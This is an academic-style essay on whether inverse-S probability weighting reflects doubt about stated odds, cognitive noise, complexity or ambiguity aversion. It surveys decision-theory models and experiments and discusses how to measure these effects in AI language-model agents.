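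Barseghyan and colleagues simulated 5,000 customers who each chose deductibles (the part of a loss they would bear themselves) for insurance against two separate losses. Rank-dependent customers tended to choose equal deductibles, and the correlation between their two choices was 0.70, compared with 0.05 for customers with distorted beliefs. When Barseghyan and colleagues refitted the belief model to the rank-dependent customers' choices, it produced a correlation of only 0.03.

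Their test works only if beliefs stay the same when the prizes change, and a suspicious agent's beliefs may change with them. *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion* (Bordley and Hazen, 1991) describes someone who treats the prize attached to an event as evidence about how likely the event is. Under reasonable conditions, such a person maximises expected utility but appears to follow SSB or weighted linear utility, two theories that depart from it. An agent that thinks red is less likely when red's prize is very large would also give red a weight that depends on its prize. The risk premiums that rose with the stakes in the Rethink Priorities benchmark are also consistent with this kind of suspicion. An agent with r = 0 would show the 15% premium at a credibility of 0.70.

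Researchers who measure beliefs face the reverse problem. For *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2013) rolled dice from one of two hidden boxes and had about 100 people bet on which box it was. The dice in one box had mostly white faces, and those in the other had mostly blue. If four faces out of five came up white, for example, the probability that the dice came from the white box was 77%. When the researchers assumed risk neutrality, the beliefs they inferred from the bets were close to the correct probabilities, but when they allowed for the risk aversion that the same people showed in separate lotteries, the inferred beliefs moved substantially towards one half.

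That pattern looks like probability weighting, but the weighting function that Antoniou and colleagues estimated from the lotteries curved in the wrong direction to explain it. In this study, a second task could separate belief from weighting because the researchers assumed that people accepted the lottery odds and weighted stated and inferred probabilities in the same way.

### Theories that read weighting as belief

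Several economists and statisticians have proposed that the curve in people is belief all along. The closest to the credibility formula is the prospective reference theory that W. Kip Viscusi published in 1989. A person starts with a reference probability r, held as firmly as if it rested on m observations, and treats the stated probability as worth n more. The probability that guides the choice is

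b(p) = (n·p + m·r)/(n + m),

which is the credibility formula with c = n/(n + m). Forty observations' worth of trust in the stated odds against ten for the reference gives c = 0.8. For a gamble with k outcomes the reference is 1/k, and the theory exempts stated probabilities of 0 and 1, which people accept as they are. This exemption explains why people pay extra to eliminate a risk. With c = 0.8 and r = 0.5, cutting a stated risk from 10% to 5% lowers the perceived risk by 4 points, and cutting it from 5% to zero lowers it by 14.

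Because the reference depends on the number of outcomes, the theory predicts that an agent can prefer a plainly worse gamble. A 10% chance of 100 is better than a gamble that pays 100 with probability 5% and 99 with probability 5%. At c = 0.8, however, the agent values the first at 18 and the second at about 21, because the second gamble's extra outcome receives a share of the reference probability. Rank-dependent utility never permits such a choice.

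Jaspersen, König-Kersting and Ragin (2026), in *Prospective reference theory*, tested for these mistakes and found that Viscusi's theory fitted people's choices of dominated gambles better than its rivals did. They had to extend the theory to produce an inverse-S curve, because the original gives a straight line between the ends.

A belief that changes when someone splits a prize in two is hard to regard as doubt about the odds, and the same formula can also describe someone who doesn't doubt them. In Jaspersen and Ragin's *A Model of Anchoring and Adjustment for Decision-Making under Risk* (2022), a person offered a 70% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $10 starts from the plain average of the prizes, $30, and adjusts toward the correct value of $38, but stops at $35. The formula gives the same $35 with a credibility of 0.625 and a reference of one half, even though this person accepts the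 stated 70%. In the 2026 experiment, people who anchored more also distinguished less well between likelihoods, so anchoring may account for part of the pattern that Viscusi attributed to imperfect information.

People can also give new information too much weight, whereas a low c would give it too little. In *Behavioral Probabilities*, Viscusi and Evans (2006) estimated the probabilities that guided people's decisions after they received new information about a risk. The new information had too much influence on these probabilities, which also differed from the ones the same people reported. An agent's own statement of how far it trusts the odds may therefore be a poor guide to the c in its choices.

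Fennell and Baddeley (2012), in *Uncertainty plus prior equals rational bias*, start from the observation that probability statements outside the laboratory are seldom exact, so a sensible person combines them with prior experience by Bayes' rule. If π(θ) is the prior over the true probability θ, and f(p | θ) is the chance of hearing the statement p when the truth is θ, the person acts on the average of θ after hearing p:

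b(p) = ∫ θ·f(p | θ)·π(θ) dθ / ∫ f(p | θ)·π(θ) dθ.

A true probability can lie much further above a stated 2% than below it, so the average of the possible values tends to be higher than 2%. The reverse happens near 100%. Fennell and Baddeley show that any reasonable prior leads people to overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. They consider priors drawn from experience, which can mislead, and priors of ignorance, which waste information. They propose combining the two.

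If the pull away from 0 and 1 bends the curve, it should be strongest at those two ends, but the usual curve for people returns to the diagonal at both. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection against accounts of this type in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*. They reanalysed the answers of 86 people who had judged the percentage of dots of one colour, and found that a model with equal precision across the whole scale fitted poorly. Fitting the data required greater precision near 0 and 1. For doubt about stated odds, the equivalent repair is to let credibility rise towards the ends, as Viscusi does abruptly by exempting certainty.

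Peters and colleagues explain the curve by the position of the person choosing. The experimenter knows the odds, while the subject may doubt the experimenter's sincerity or their own grasp of the rules, and so allows for a wider range of outcomes. Their formula comes from someone who must estimate probabilities by counting. An outcome that makes up a share p̂ of T observations has a standard error of roughly √(p̂/T), which is large relative to p̂ when the outcome is rare. To avoid surprises, the person adds this error to each estimate and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

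w(i) = (p̂(i) + √(p̂(i)/T)) / Σ(p̂(j) + √(p̂(j)/T)).

With ten observations and two outcomes, a probability of 5% becomes about 9%, and 95% becomes about 91%. The correction disappears as the number of observations grows. Peters and colleagues also fitted a simpler version to Tversky and Kahneman's data. In this version, the subject's bell curve of outcomes is wider than the experimenter's and slightly shifted. A curve 1.6 times as wide fit the data about as well as the standard formulas.

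A good fit is little evidence for the mechanism when several curves fit equally well. The counting account is also hard to apply to stated odds, because a prompt that mentions 5% gives no series of observations and so no value for T. It implies stronger weighting after a short history of payoffs than after an exact, trusted statement of the odds, but the curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to frontier reasoning models became straighter when histories replaced stated odds. This counts only slightly against the account, because the exponents came from only three pairs of gambles. Even this account doesn't reduce the curve to belief alone, because the person in it adds a standard error to every estimate out of a dislike of surprises, which is an attitude to uncertainty.

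In *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, the statistician Joseph Kadane (1992) defends expected utility as a standard of rational choice. He argues that the expectation must use the chooser's own beliefs, which may include some probability that whoever makes the offer is behaving strategically. On this view, neither Ellsberg's problem nor Maurice Allais's older one is a paradox.

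In Allais's problem, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2, expected utility accounts for the second preference, since 0.12 exceeds 0.11, but not the first, since the gamble is worth 1.01 and the sure million only 1. But suppose the person suspects, with probability 2%, that the organiser will rig any gamble that can pay nothing so that it pays nothing. The first gamble is then worth about 0.99, less than the sure million. Both gambles in the second pair lose 2% of their value, so their order doesn't change.

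A 2% suspicion is modest, but the explanation is weak because we can assume whatever suspicion fits the choices. In the example, the suspicion must not extend to the sure payment. In Ellsberg's, the bettor must suspect cheating against whichever color they bet on, red or black. The explanation rules out very little unless someone measures the suspicion separately or changes the procedure to make cheating impossible.

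### Doubt about the odds, the organiser and the payment

In the credibility formula, r is the probability the agent gives an event if the stated odds are false. If that probability is r for red, it should be 1 − r for black, so the agent's prices for the two sides of a bet add up to the whole prize. With strategic suspicion, r falls to 0 for whichever side the agent bets on. An agent that doubts it will be paid may accept the odds entirely and still give a probability q below 1 to receiving what it wins.

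The table gives the prices of an agent with linear utility and no weighting function, with c or q equal to 0.8.

| Stated probability | Doubt about the odds, r = 0.5 | Strategic suspicion, r = 0 | Doubt about payment, gamble only | Doubt about payment, sure amount too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 25% | 30 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 75% | 70 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
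| 95% | 86 | 76 | 76 | 95 |

Only doubt about the odds raises the price of the long shot, so strategic suspicion and distrust of the payer cannot produce an inverse S by themselves. In these prices, both look like plain risk aversion and are indistinguishable from each other, but they respond to different changes in procedure. Letting the agent pick its side after the organiser has fixed the odds should remove strategic suspicion, but not distrust of the payer. An agent may also decline to settle on any single r, which requires a model of ambiguity.

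Doubt about payment matters for language models because many prompts promise money or tokens that the model has little reason to expect. The agent may think the payer will pay with probability q, whether it takes the sure amount or wins the gamble. With u(0) = 0, its certainty equivalent CE for a gamble that pays x with probability p then satisfies q·u(CE) = q·p·u(x). The q cancels, so CE is the same as if the agent fully trusted the payer. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore think payment very unlikely and still reveal its risk attitude correctly, provided it chooses carefully.

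### The common-ratio effect

The cancellation fails when the agent weights probabilities. Consider a choice between 100 for certain and an 80% chance of 130. Under the Prelec curve with α = 0.62 and linear utility, the gamble is worth 88, so the agent takes the sure amount. If the experimenter divides both probabilities by four, the agent chooses between a 25% chance of 100, worth 29, and a 20% chance of 130, worth 34. It now prefers the larger prize. Expected utility rules out this reversal, called the common-ratio effect, because dividing both probabilities by the same number divides both expected utilities by that number.

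Doubt about payment divides both probabilities in the same way, without any change to the prompt. Suppose an agent is choosing between a sure 100 and an 80% chance of 130. It thinks that any win has only an 80% chance of being paid, and it applies its weighting function to the overall chance of receiving the money. The sure amount becomes an 80% chance of 100, which it values at 67, and the gamble becomes a 64% chance of 130, which it values at 71. It takes the gamble, although it would have chosen the sure amount if it trusted the payer. An agent without a weighting function takes the gamble either way, because the gamble has the higher expected value both with trust (104 against 100) and with doubt (83 against 80).

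The formal condition is that w(q·p)/w(q·p′), for p larger than p′, gets closer to 1 as q falls. Prelec calls this subproportionality and notes that it is independent of the features that make up the inverse-S shape, such as crossing the diagonal from above. The effect therefore doesn't establish the whole curve. It doesn't establish weighting either, because a doubting agent with no weighting function can show the same effect. If the agent with c = 0.8 and r = 0.5 accepts a stated certainty as certain, it values the 80% chance of 130 at 96 and takes the sure 100. At the lower odds, it values the gamble on 100 at 30 and the gamble on 130 at 34, so it switches to the gamble on 130.

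Equal doubt about every payment can also hide a weighting function. If an agent doubts the sure amounts in a price list as much as the gamble, its certainty equivalent solves w(q)·CE = w(q·p)·100, where q is the agent's probability that a payment will be made. For the Prelec agent, a q of 0.8 raises the certainty equivalent of the 95% gamble from 85 to 94.7, just below the gamble's average payoff of 95. If an experimenter then convinced the agent that the money was real, the certainty equivalent would fall back to 85, and the experimenter could easily but wrongly conclude that real stakes had made the agent more averse to risk.

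## Noise, complexity and arithmetic as other causes of the curve

An agent may accept the stated 95% and have no aversion to risk, yet still pay only 86 because it cannot work out what the gamble is worth. Such errors tend to move prices towards the middle of the range, which produces much the same curve as doubt about the odds.

Suppose an agent prices a gamble for 100 at its average payoff four times out of five, and otherwise names an amount between 0 and 100 at random. Its mean prices for stated chances of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% are 14, 30, 50, 70 and 86, exactly the prices that the earlier doubting agent gives with c = 0.8 and r = 0.5. The two agents differ only in how their answers are spread around these means. For the 95% gamble, the erratic agent's median price is 95, while the doubting agent names 86 every time.

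### Cognitive uncertainty

Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, propose a subtler kind of error. People often sense that they don't know exactly what a gamble is worth to them, and they compensate by moving towards a default. In the model, a person acts as if they had seen only a noisy version of the probability p and combined it with a prior centred on a default d. On average, this gives

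w(p) = s·p + (1 − s)·d, with s = A/(A + N),

where A is the variance of the prior and N the variance of the noise. If A is four times N and the default is 50%, s is 0.8 and the person treats a 95% chance as 86%. This is the credibility formula with s in place of c and d in place of r. The person distrusts their own handling of the number rather than the number itself, and a single set of prices cannot distinguish the two.

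Enke and Graeber therefore directly measured people's uncertainty about their own valuations. They had 700 people price gambles online using lists of sure amounts. After each list, people moved a slider to complete the sentence "I am certain that the lottery is worth between x and y to me". In 55% of cases, the range was wider than the one-dollar step in the list. Across gains and losses, the slope of the weighting line was 0.65 for people who reported no uncertainty and 0.34 for those who reported the maximum. The relationship also held across decisions by the same person. But a slope of 0.65 is far below 1, so something other than reported uncertainty also flattens the curve.

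The formula gives a straight line, as Viscusi's does, if the noise is the same at every probability. But people reported being least sure at intermediate probabilities and most sure near 0 and 1, and letting the noise vary in the same way bends the line into an inverse S.

Enke and Graeber used compound lotteries to raise unsureness. Instead of a 70% chance of $20, for example, people saw a lottery in which a computer draws a whole number n from 60 to 80, with each number equally likely, and pays $20 with probability n%. The overall chance is still 70%. For gains, the slope fell from 0.62 to 0.32. In a separate group, an ambiguous version, which gave the range for n but not how n was chosen, lowered the slope from 0.74 to 0.54. Reported unsureness rose by 23% with compound lotteries and 26% with ambiguous ones.

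Attributing the flatter curves to unsureness assumes that the new formats affect choices in no other way. That is doubtful for the ambiguous lotteries, because people may have views about who picked n and why. The compound lotteries give people less reason for such suspicion, yet they flattened the curve more. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) concluded that aversion to complexity affects choices separately from aversion to ambiguity, using lotteries that ranged from a simple one, through complicated ones with known risks, to one like Ellsberg's urn.

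Another experiment by Enke and Graeber changed the default. One group of people saw a gamble with 80 red balls that pay $20 and 20 blue balls that pay nothing. For another group, the losing balls were divided among nine colours, so there were ten possible outcomes instead of two, but the odds were the same. If the default gives every outcome an equal chance, the default chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%. Prices for gains fell by about 10% of the prize, and by more among people who reported being less sure. For losses, the effect was small and could have been chance. Purely random answers wouldn't produce the drop, because both groups saw the same list of prices. Viscusi's theory also predicts the drop, because its reference probability is one divided by the number of outcomes. The experiment therefore does not separate noise from imperfect trust in the odds.

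### Riskless mirrors

If the curve comes from difficulty, it should also appear where there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes each contain $25 and 10 are empty. The lottery version pays whatever is in one box opened at random. The "mirror" version pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain, so pricing it at any other amount is a mistake.

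In the main experiment, 184 participants priced both lotteries and mirrors. They overvalued mirrors of long shots and undervalued mirrors of near-certainties, and did the reverse for losses. Across gains and losses, this pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who showed it strongly in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made the arithmetic easier but changed little. Oprea concludes that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem rather than failing at the sums. With students and five times the incentives, the pattern weakened in both, and was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

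Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median price of a mirror was its correct value, while median lottery prices followed prospect theory. About 21% of all participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, valued some prospect below a plainly worse one, such as a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance of $25. Some participants may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries, and others may have answered carelessly, which pulls average prices towards the middle of the list.

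In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answers that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each mistake before continuing. He also shows that the pattern in mirrors persists among the error-free participants when he uses means instead of medians. About three quarters of their mispricings were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained similar.

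The erratic agent described earlier shows how medians and means can differ in this way. Most of its prices are correct, so the median is too, but a minority of random prices shifts the mean. The three-quarters figure doesn't rule out carelessness either. On a list running evenly from $0 to $25, a random answer is too high nine times out of ten for a 10% chance of $25, and three times out of four for a 25% chance. I think the mirrors show that error can produce the whole pattern, but not that it does so in people who understand the task. Choices between two options might settle this, because random answers cannot produce the curve there, but the evidence conflicts. Wu found large differences between mirrors and lotteries in such choices, while Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider that found almost none.

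A mirror carries no risk, but people still have to believe the description of the boxes to price it correctly. Someone who suspects that fewer than 90 boxes contain $25 will underprice the mirror as well as the lottery.

### Comparison complexity

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, locate the difficulty in the comparison between a gamble and the amounts on the list. In their model, a comparison gets easier as the ratio of the difference in value to the dissimilarity of the options increases. For a chance p of 100 against a sure amount z, with linear utility, the ratio is

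|100p − z| / (p·(100 − z) + (1 − p)·z).

The denominator is the average gap between the payoffs when both options are ranked from worst to best. A 95% chance of 100 and a sure 86 differ in expected value by 9, and the ratio is 0.51. A 50% chance of 100 and a sure 41 also differ by 9, but the ratio is 0.18, because the sure amount is far from both possible payoffs.

In a choice between two options, a low ratio makes answers noisy, but people still choose the better option more often. A price list also adds a bias, because a person who cannot tell how the gamble compares with any of the sure amounts, but knows how those amounts rank among themselves, will place the gamble near the middle of the list. When the chance of winning is near 0% or 100%, the comparisons are easy and the prices are accurate. In between, long shots are priced too high and likely wins too low, which gives an inverse-S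 curve.

The account predicts that the pattern will reverse if people answer in probabilities. Suppose someone has to name the probability of winning 100 that is as good as a sure 5. With linear utility and no weighting, the answer should be 5%, but a pull towards the middle might raise it to 14%. A researcher who ignored this pull would conclude that w(0.14) = 0.05, and so that the person underweights small probabilities. Shubatt and Yang assigned each of 302 people to answer with either prices in money or probabilities. The prices gave the usual inverse S, and the probabilities gave the reverse. Earlier papers explained this kind of reversal by loss aversion, but Shubatt and Yang also produced a matching reversal with delayed payments, where there are no probabilities to weight.

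They tested the ratio on more than a million choices between lotteries, covering nearly 10,000 problems. When people faced the same problem again, they changed their answer about 16% of the time for the easiest comparisons and nearly 30% for the hardest. A model that combines expected utility with noise that depends on the ratio explained 72% of the variation in choice rates, compared with 59% for cumulative prospect theory.

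If an experimenter measures matching probabilities with a list of probabilities, the same pull towards the middle of the list can look like insensitivity to likelihood.

### Bayesian encoding of probabilities

The distortion may also arise when a person takes in the number, before any valuation. In the model that Tong and colleagues fitted to judgments of dots, the mind stores a probability as a noisy signal, then combines the signal with a prior to estimate the original. If signals are more precise near 0 and 1, the estimates shift away from those ends. A signal that suggests 5% could have come from a slightly smaller or larger value, but larger values produce more scattered signals, so more of the plausible values are larger. The prior also pulls estimates towards the probabilities that the person expects to encounter.

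Besides the dot task, Tong and colleagues used gamble prices from 75 people and 187,150 choices by 153 people. In all three datasets, the best-fitting model had the highest precision near the ends of the probability scale, although the fit did not require this. The dot task is the most informative about doubt because participants are not told a probability that they could disbelieve. The gamble data are less informative because the analysis assumes that people accepted the stated odds, so any disbelief would be absorbed into the estimated precision or the prior.

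In a new experiment, 26 people judged proportions of dots. The proportions clustered around two values, one below 50% and one above. Judgments moved towards both values, but the shape of the estimated precision did not change. The curve should therefore depend partly on which probabilities an experiment includes.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent that calculates the average payoff and chooses by it has none of this noise. Most frontier reasoning models do this in simple gambles, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that formats that make the calculation easier bring agents closer to neutrality. Noise is a more plausible explanation when an agent must answer at once. Wang and colleagues barred their models from reasoning or calculating expected values, so the exponents they fitted may partly measure how well each model estimates an average without calculating it.

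Repeating a prompt reveals only part of an agent's error. The accounts of human choice assume noise that changes from one decision to the next, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Changing the wording, the order of the options or the size of the prize is more likely to reveal such an error. The conversational models whose answers changed with the order of the options made this kind of error.

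A neutral price doesn't always rule out a pull to the centre either. In the basic Rethink Priorities test, the gamble's average payoff was also the midpoint of the sure amounts, so an agent that settled on the middle of the range would have looked neutral. Gambles at 5% and 95% don't have this weakness if the list of sure amounts covers the whole range of payoffs. Putting each choice in a separate prompt also helps, because the agent then sees no list.

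### Changing only the credibility of the odds

Suppose two prompts offer the same gamble in the same format and differ only in how often the source of the odds has been right before. The table shows what each account predicts when the source's record gets worse, and what it predicts when the agent answers in probabilities instead of money.

| Cause of the curve | Less credible odds | Answers in probabilities |
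|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the odds | Prices move towards the value at r | Same curve |
| Risk attitude alone | No change | Same curve |
| Cognitive uncertainty | No change, unless valuation gets harder | Reversed curve if the answer, not the stated probability, shrinks to a default |
| Comparison complexity | No change, unless comparisons get harder | Reversed curve |
| Bayesian encoding | No change | Same curve |

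The doubting agent with c = 0.8 and r = 0.5 pays 14 for a 5% chance of 100. When asked which stated chance of 100 is worth as much as a sure 14, it answers 5%. An agent that does not doubt the stated odds, but whose answers drift towards the middle, would name a figure above 14%.

The exceptions in the table matter because a poor record also makes a gamble harder to value. Enke and Graeber's ambiguous lotteries flattened the curve even though the midpoint of each range equalled the original probability, so a flatter curve after a warning about the source does not prove that the agent disbelieves the stated odds. A more specific test is to tell the agent the chance of winning if the stated odds are false. With c at 0.8, raising that chance from 20% to 80% should increase a doubting agent's price by 12 at every stated probability. An agent that ignores the warning and shrinks its answers towards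 a fixed default should not change its price.

Letting the agent calculate should remove a curve caused by noise and leave one caused by doubt. The result is easier to interpret if the curve remains. If it disappears, the agent may have stopped making errors, or it may have treated the prompt as an arithmetic problem and set aside doubts that would still affect its choices elsewhere.

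## Ambiguity models applied to odds that may be false

The credibility formula requires a value for r, the chance of winning if the stated odds are false, but an agent may have no basis for choosing one. Suppose a prompt states a 70% chance of winning 100. The agent gives this statement a credibility of 0.8 and thinks that, if it is false, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Its overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.2, so it is between 56% and 76%.

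Economists have proposed several rules for pricing a bet when the agent knows the chance only within a range. To keep the comparison simple, the agents below that follow these rules have linear utility and no probability weighting.

### The Bayesian benchmark

A Bayesian agent describes all its uncertainty with probabilities. It has a probability distribution over the chances that might hold if the stated odds are false, but only the average of that distribution affects the price. If the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average is one half and the price is 56 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. Other averages give prices between 56 and 76. The rule has no term for an attitude to ambiguity, so the price reflects only the agent's beliefs.

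The central assumption is the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, and a coin toss will decide whether it receives the one it chooses or a third gamble, C. The axiom requires the agent to still prefer A to B. The other rules below all give up this axiom for some gambles.

The main objection is that the axioms require a probability without showing which one to adopt. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) describes a 70-year-old smoker who enters his details into five online calculators and gets ten-year heart disease risks of 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. Someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn can treat the colours as equally likely because nothing distinguishes them. The smoker has too much information to treat all risks that way, but not enough to settle on one. An agent that doubts the odds in a prompt is in much the same position,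 since false odds in a sales pitch, for example, are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Maxmin expected utility

In maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, an agent has a set C of probability distributions and values each gamble f by the worst of them:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Here E_P is the average under the distribution P. To apply the rule to doubtful odds, let P₀ be the stated odds and let C contain every distribution of the form c·P₀ + (1 − c)·Q, where Q can be any distribution. Statisticians call this a contaminated prior. In the worst case in the example, the agent never wins if the stated odds are false, so the price is 56.

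Ellsberg proposed nearly the same rule in 1961. His rule, as Machina and Siniscalchi explain, gives a weight ρ, the "degree of confidence", to a person's best estimate and the remaining weight to the worst of the distributions that still seem reasonable. If every distribution seems reasonable, ρ has the same role as c. Without such a weight, the agent would pay nothing however credible the stated odds were, because the worst chance it considers possible is zero.

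Maxmin keeps independence only when the third gamble is a sure amount or has known odds. Otherwise independence can fail, as it does in the example. A complementary bet, which pays 100 if the original bet loses, has a worst-case chance of winning of 24%, so the agent prefers a sure 30. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the agent receives its choice or the original bet. If it chooses the complementary bet, its chance of winning 100 is exactly one half whatever the true odds, and the arrangement is worth 50. If it chooses the sure 30, the arrangement is worth only 15 + 28 = 43. The agent switches to the complementary bet because that bet now protects it against the unknown odds. A second axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that mixing two equally good gambles in this way never makes the agent worse off.

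Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that the worst-case rule seems "almost paranoid", as if nature chose the odds to spite the agent. They reply that C need not contain every distribution the agent considers possible. A small set may reflect good information or a relaxed attitude to ambiguity. Allowing smaller sets makes the rule less extreme, but C then reflects both the agent's beliefs and its attitude to ambiguity. For example, an agent that gave the stated odds a credibility of only 0.6 would also pay 56 if it disregarded any chance below 35% in the case where the odds are false.

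### Alpha-maxmin

A less extreme rule gives a weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best:

V(f) = α·min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α)·max E_P[u(f)], with P in C.

This α is unrelated to the exponent in Prelec's formula. In the example, the price is 76 − 20α, which is 56 at α = 1 and 66 at α = ½. The set C is supposed to represent the ambiguity the agent perceives, and α the agent's aversion to it.

The agent's choices do not cleanly separate α from its beliefs about the chances. The agent pays 61 with α = ¾. An agent with α = 1 also pays 61 if it thinks that false odds could mean any chance from 25% to 75%, and the two agents would pay the same as each other for the complementary bet. Machina and Siniscalchi therefore caution against reading α as a measure of ambiguity aversion.

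The rule retains independence for mixtures with known odds and drops uncertainty aversion. Its axiomatic foundations are weak. A set of axioms published in 2004 seemed to support it, but later work showed that, with finitely many states of the world, these axioms hold only if α is 0 or 1. Other axioms support the rule in special settings, such as an experiment repeated infinitely many times.

### The smooth model

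Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji's smooth model of 2005 gives the agent a belief μ about which distribution is the true one, and a function φ that it applies to the expected utility under each:

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_P[u(f)])].

The agent's belief is μ and its attitude to ambiguity is φ. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes uncertainty about its chances, much as concave utility makes an agent dislike uncertainty about money.

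Suppose the agent puts probability 0.8 on a 70% chance of winning and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. Let φ be the square root. The average square root over the evenly spread chances is 2/3, so the overall average is 0.8 × √0.7 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.803. Squaring this gives 0.644, or a price of about 64.4. If φ were the logarithm instead, the price would be 61.5.

The result depends on whether the agent treats credibility as ambiguous or as an ordinary risk. This calculation applies φ to the whole question of whether the stated odds are true. An agent might instead treat its 0.8 probability that they are true as an ordinary risk, and apply φ only to the remaining range from 56% to 76%. It would then pay 65.9. Gilboa and Marinacci note that the smooth rule approaches the worst case in the support of μ as ambiguity aversion increases. That worst case is 56 if credibility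 is an ordinary risk, but zero if it is part of μ.

The model gives up independence by treating a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. In one derivation, an agent that multiplies the probabilities of the two stages must be neutral to ambiguity. Experiments with compound lotteries can test this link.

Critics object that the agent needs a belief about every possible distribution, and that bets on which distribution is true may not be observable. This matters less for stated odds, because anyone who can open the urn and check the informant's figure can also offer a bet on whether it is correct. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that φ then measures only how much more risk averse the agent is about one kind of uncertainty than about another.

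Varying the size of an urn can distinguish the smooth model from alpha-maxmin. Suppose an urn contains only red and black balls, and the agent considers every composition equally likely. Under the smooth model with the square-root function, a bet of 100 on red is worth 25 if the urn holds one ball, 32 if it holds two and 44 if it holds a hundred, because extreme compositions become less probable as the urn grows. An alpha-maxmin agent that considers every composition possible values the bet the same in all three cases. In *More Ambiguous or More Complex?* (Aydogan, Berger and Théroude, 2023), a new experiment and earlier data showed that people tended to prefer larger urns, as the smooth model predicts, but not when the alternative was an urn with a single ball. That urn is the most ambiguous but also the simplest, with only two possible compositions. The paper concludes that people respond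 to complexity as well as ambiguity.

### Choquet expected utility

David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, published in 1989, replaces the probability distribution with a capacity ν. A capacity assigns 0 to an impossible event and 1 to a certain one, and never assigns an event a lower value than any part of it, but its values need not add up as probabilities do. An agent could assign 0.56 to winning and 0.24 to losing, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

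The Choquet integral ranks a gamble's payoffs from best to worst. It weights the best payoff by the capacity of its event, and each later payoff by the amount the capacity rises when its event joins the better ones. These weights add up to 1. Multiplying each payoff by the capacity of its own event can instead value a gamble above its best payoff. Suppose each of three possible events has a capacity of one half. A gamble that pays 7, 8 or 9 would then be worth 12, more than a sure 10. The Choquet integral values it between 8 and 8.5, depending on the capacities of pairs of events. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which ν(E) = w(P(E)).

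With ten possible outcomes, a capacity requires 1,022 separate numbers. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007), in *Choice under uncertainty with the best and worst in mind*, propose a much simpler version, the neo-additive capacity. For any event that is neither impossible nor certain,

ν(E) = c·P₀(E) + (1 − c)·(1 − α).

The agent gives weight c to the stated odds and splits the rest between the worst payoff and the best. This gives the same prices as alpha-maxmin with the contaminated prior, so the agent pays 61 when α = ¾.

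The formula is also the credibility formula with 1 − α in place of r. So a pessimistic agent with α = ¾ and a Bayesian agent that puts r at 25% pay the same for this bet at every stated probability between 0 and 1. A curve fitted to those prices would show how much weight the agent gives to the stated odds, but not whether its pessimism comes from belief or attitude.

Choquet expected utility retains independence only for gambles that rank the possible events in the same order, since mixing such gambles provides no protection against unknown odds. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the modeller must list every state of the world and specify the capacity of every event, which is often impractical. A capacity also combines belief and attitude in one number. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) supplies the axioms for a version with two Choquet integrals, one pessimistic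 and one optimistic. This version allows attitudes to vary across events but adds still more numbers to estimate.

Most of these models reduce to expected utility when the odds are known, so they cannot describe an agent that dislikes ambiguity and also applies probability weighting to odds it believes. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) extends the Choquet model to describe such an agent. The agent first converts the uncertain gamble into one with definite odds, here 56%, using its Choquet capacity. It then evaluates that gamble by whatever rule it uses for known risks.

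### Prices for both sides of the bet

The table shows what each agent pays for the original bet and for the complementary one.

| Rule | Belief | Attitude | Original bet | Complementary bet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, r = ½ | c and r | None | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Maxmin, contaminated prior | Part of C | Part of C | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = ½ | C | α | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Smooth, square root | μ | φ | 64.4 | 32.7 | 97.1 |
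| Neo-additive, α = ¾ | P₀ and c | α | 61 | 29 | 90 |

A Bayesian's prices for bets on the two sides always add up to the prize, as they do with simple doubt about the odds. A lower sum means the agent uses a lower chance of winning for whichever side it bets on.

Ambiguity aversion and strategic suspicion can both cause this. The maxmin agent values each bet as if the worst case held, while a suspicious agent believes that the organiser has arranged the worst case. If both give the stated odds a credibility of 0.8, they pay the same prices, 56 and 24. An agent that accepts the odds also pays these prices if it thinks winnings have only an 80% chance of being paid but trusts the sure amounts. Offering the two bets as a package can identify this doubt about payment, because the package is worth 100 to the maxmin and suspicious agents but only 80 to the agent that doubts it will be paid. Only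 a change in procedure, such as letting the agent choose its side of the bet late, can separate ambiguity aversion from suspicion.

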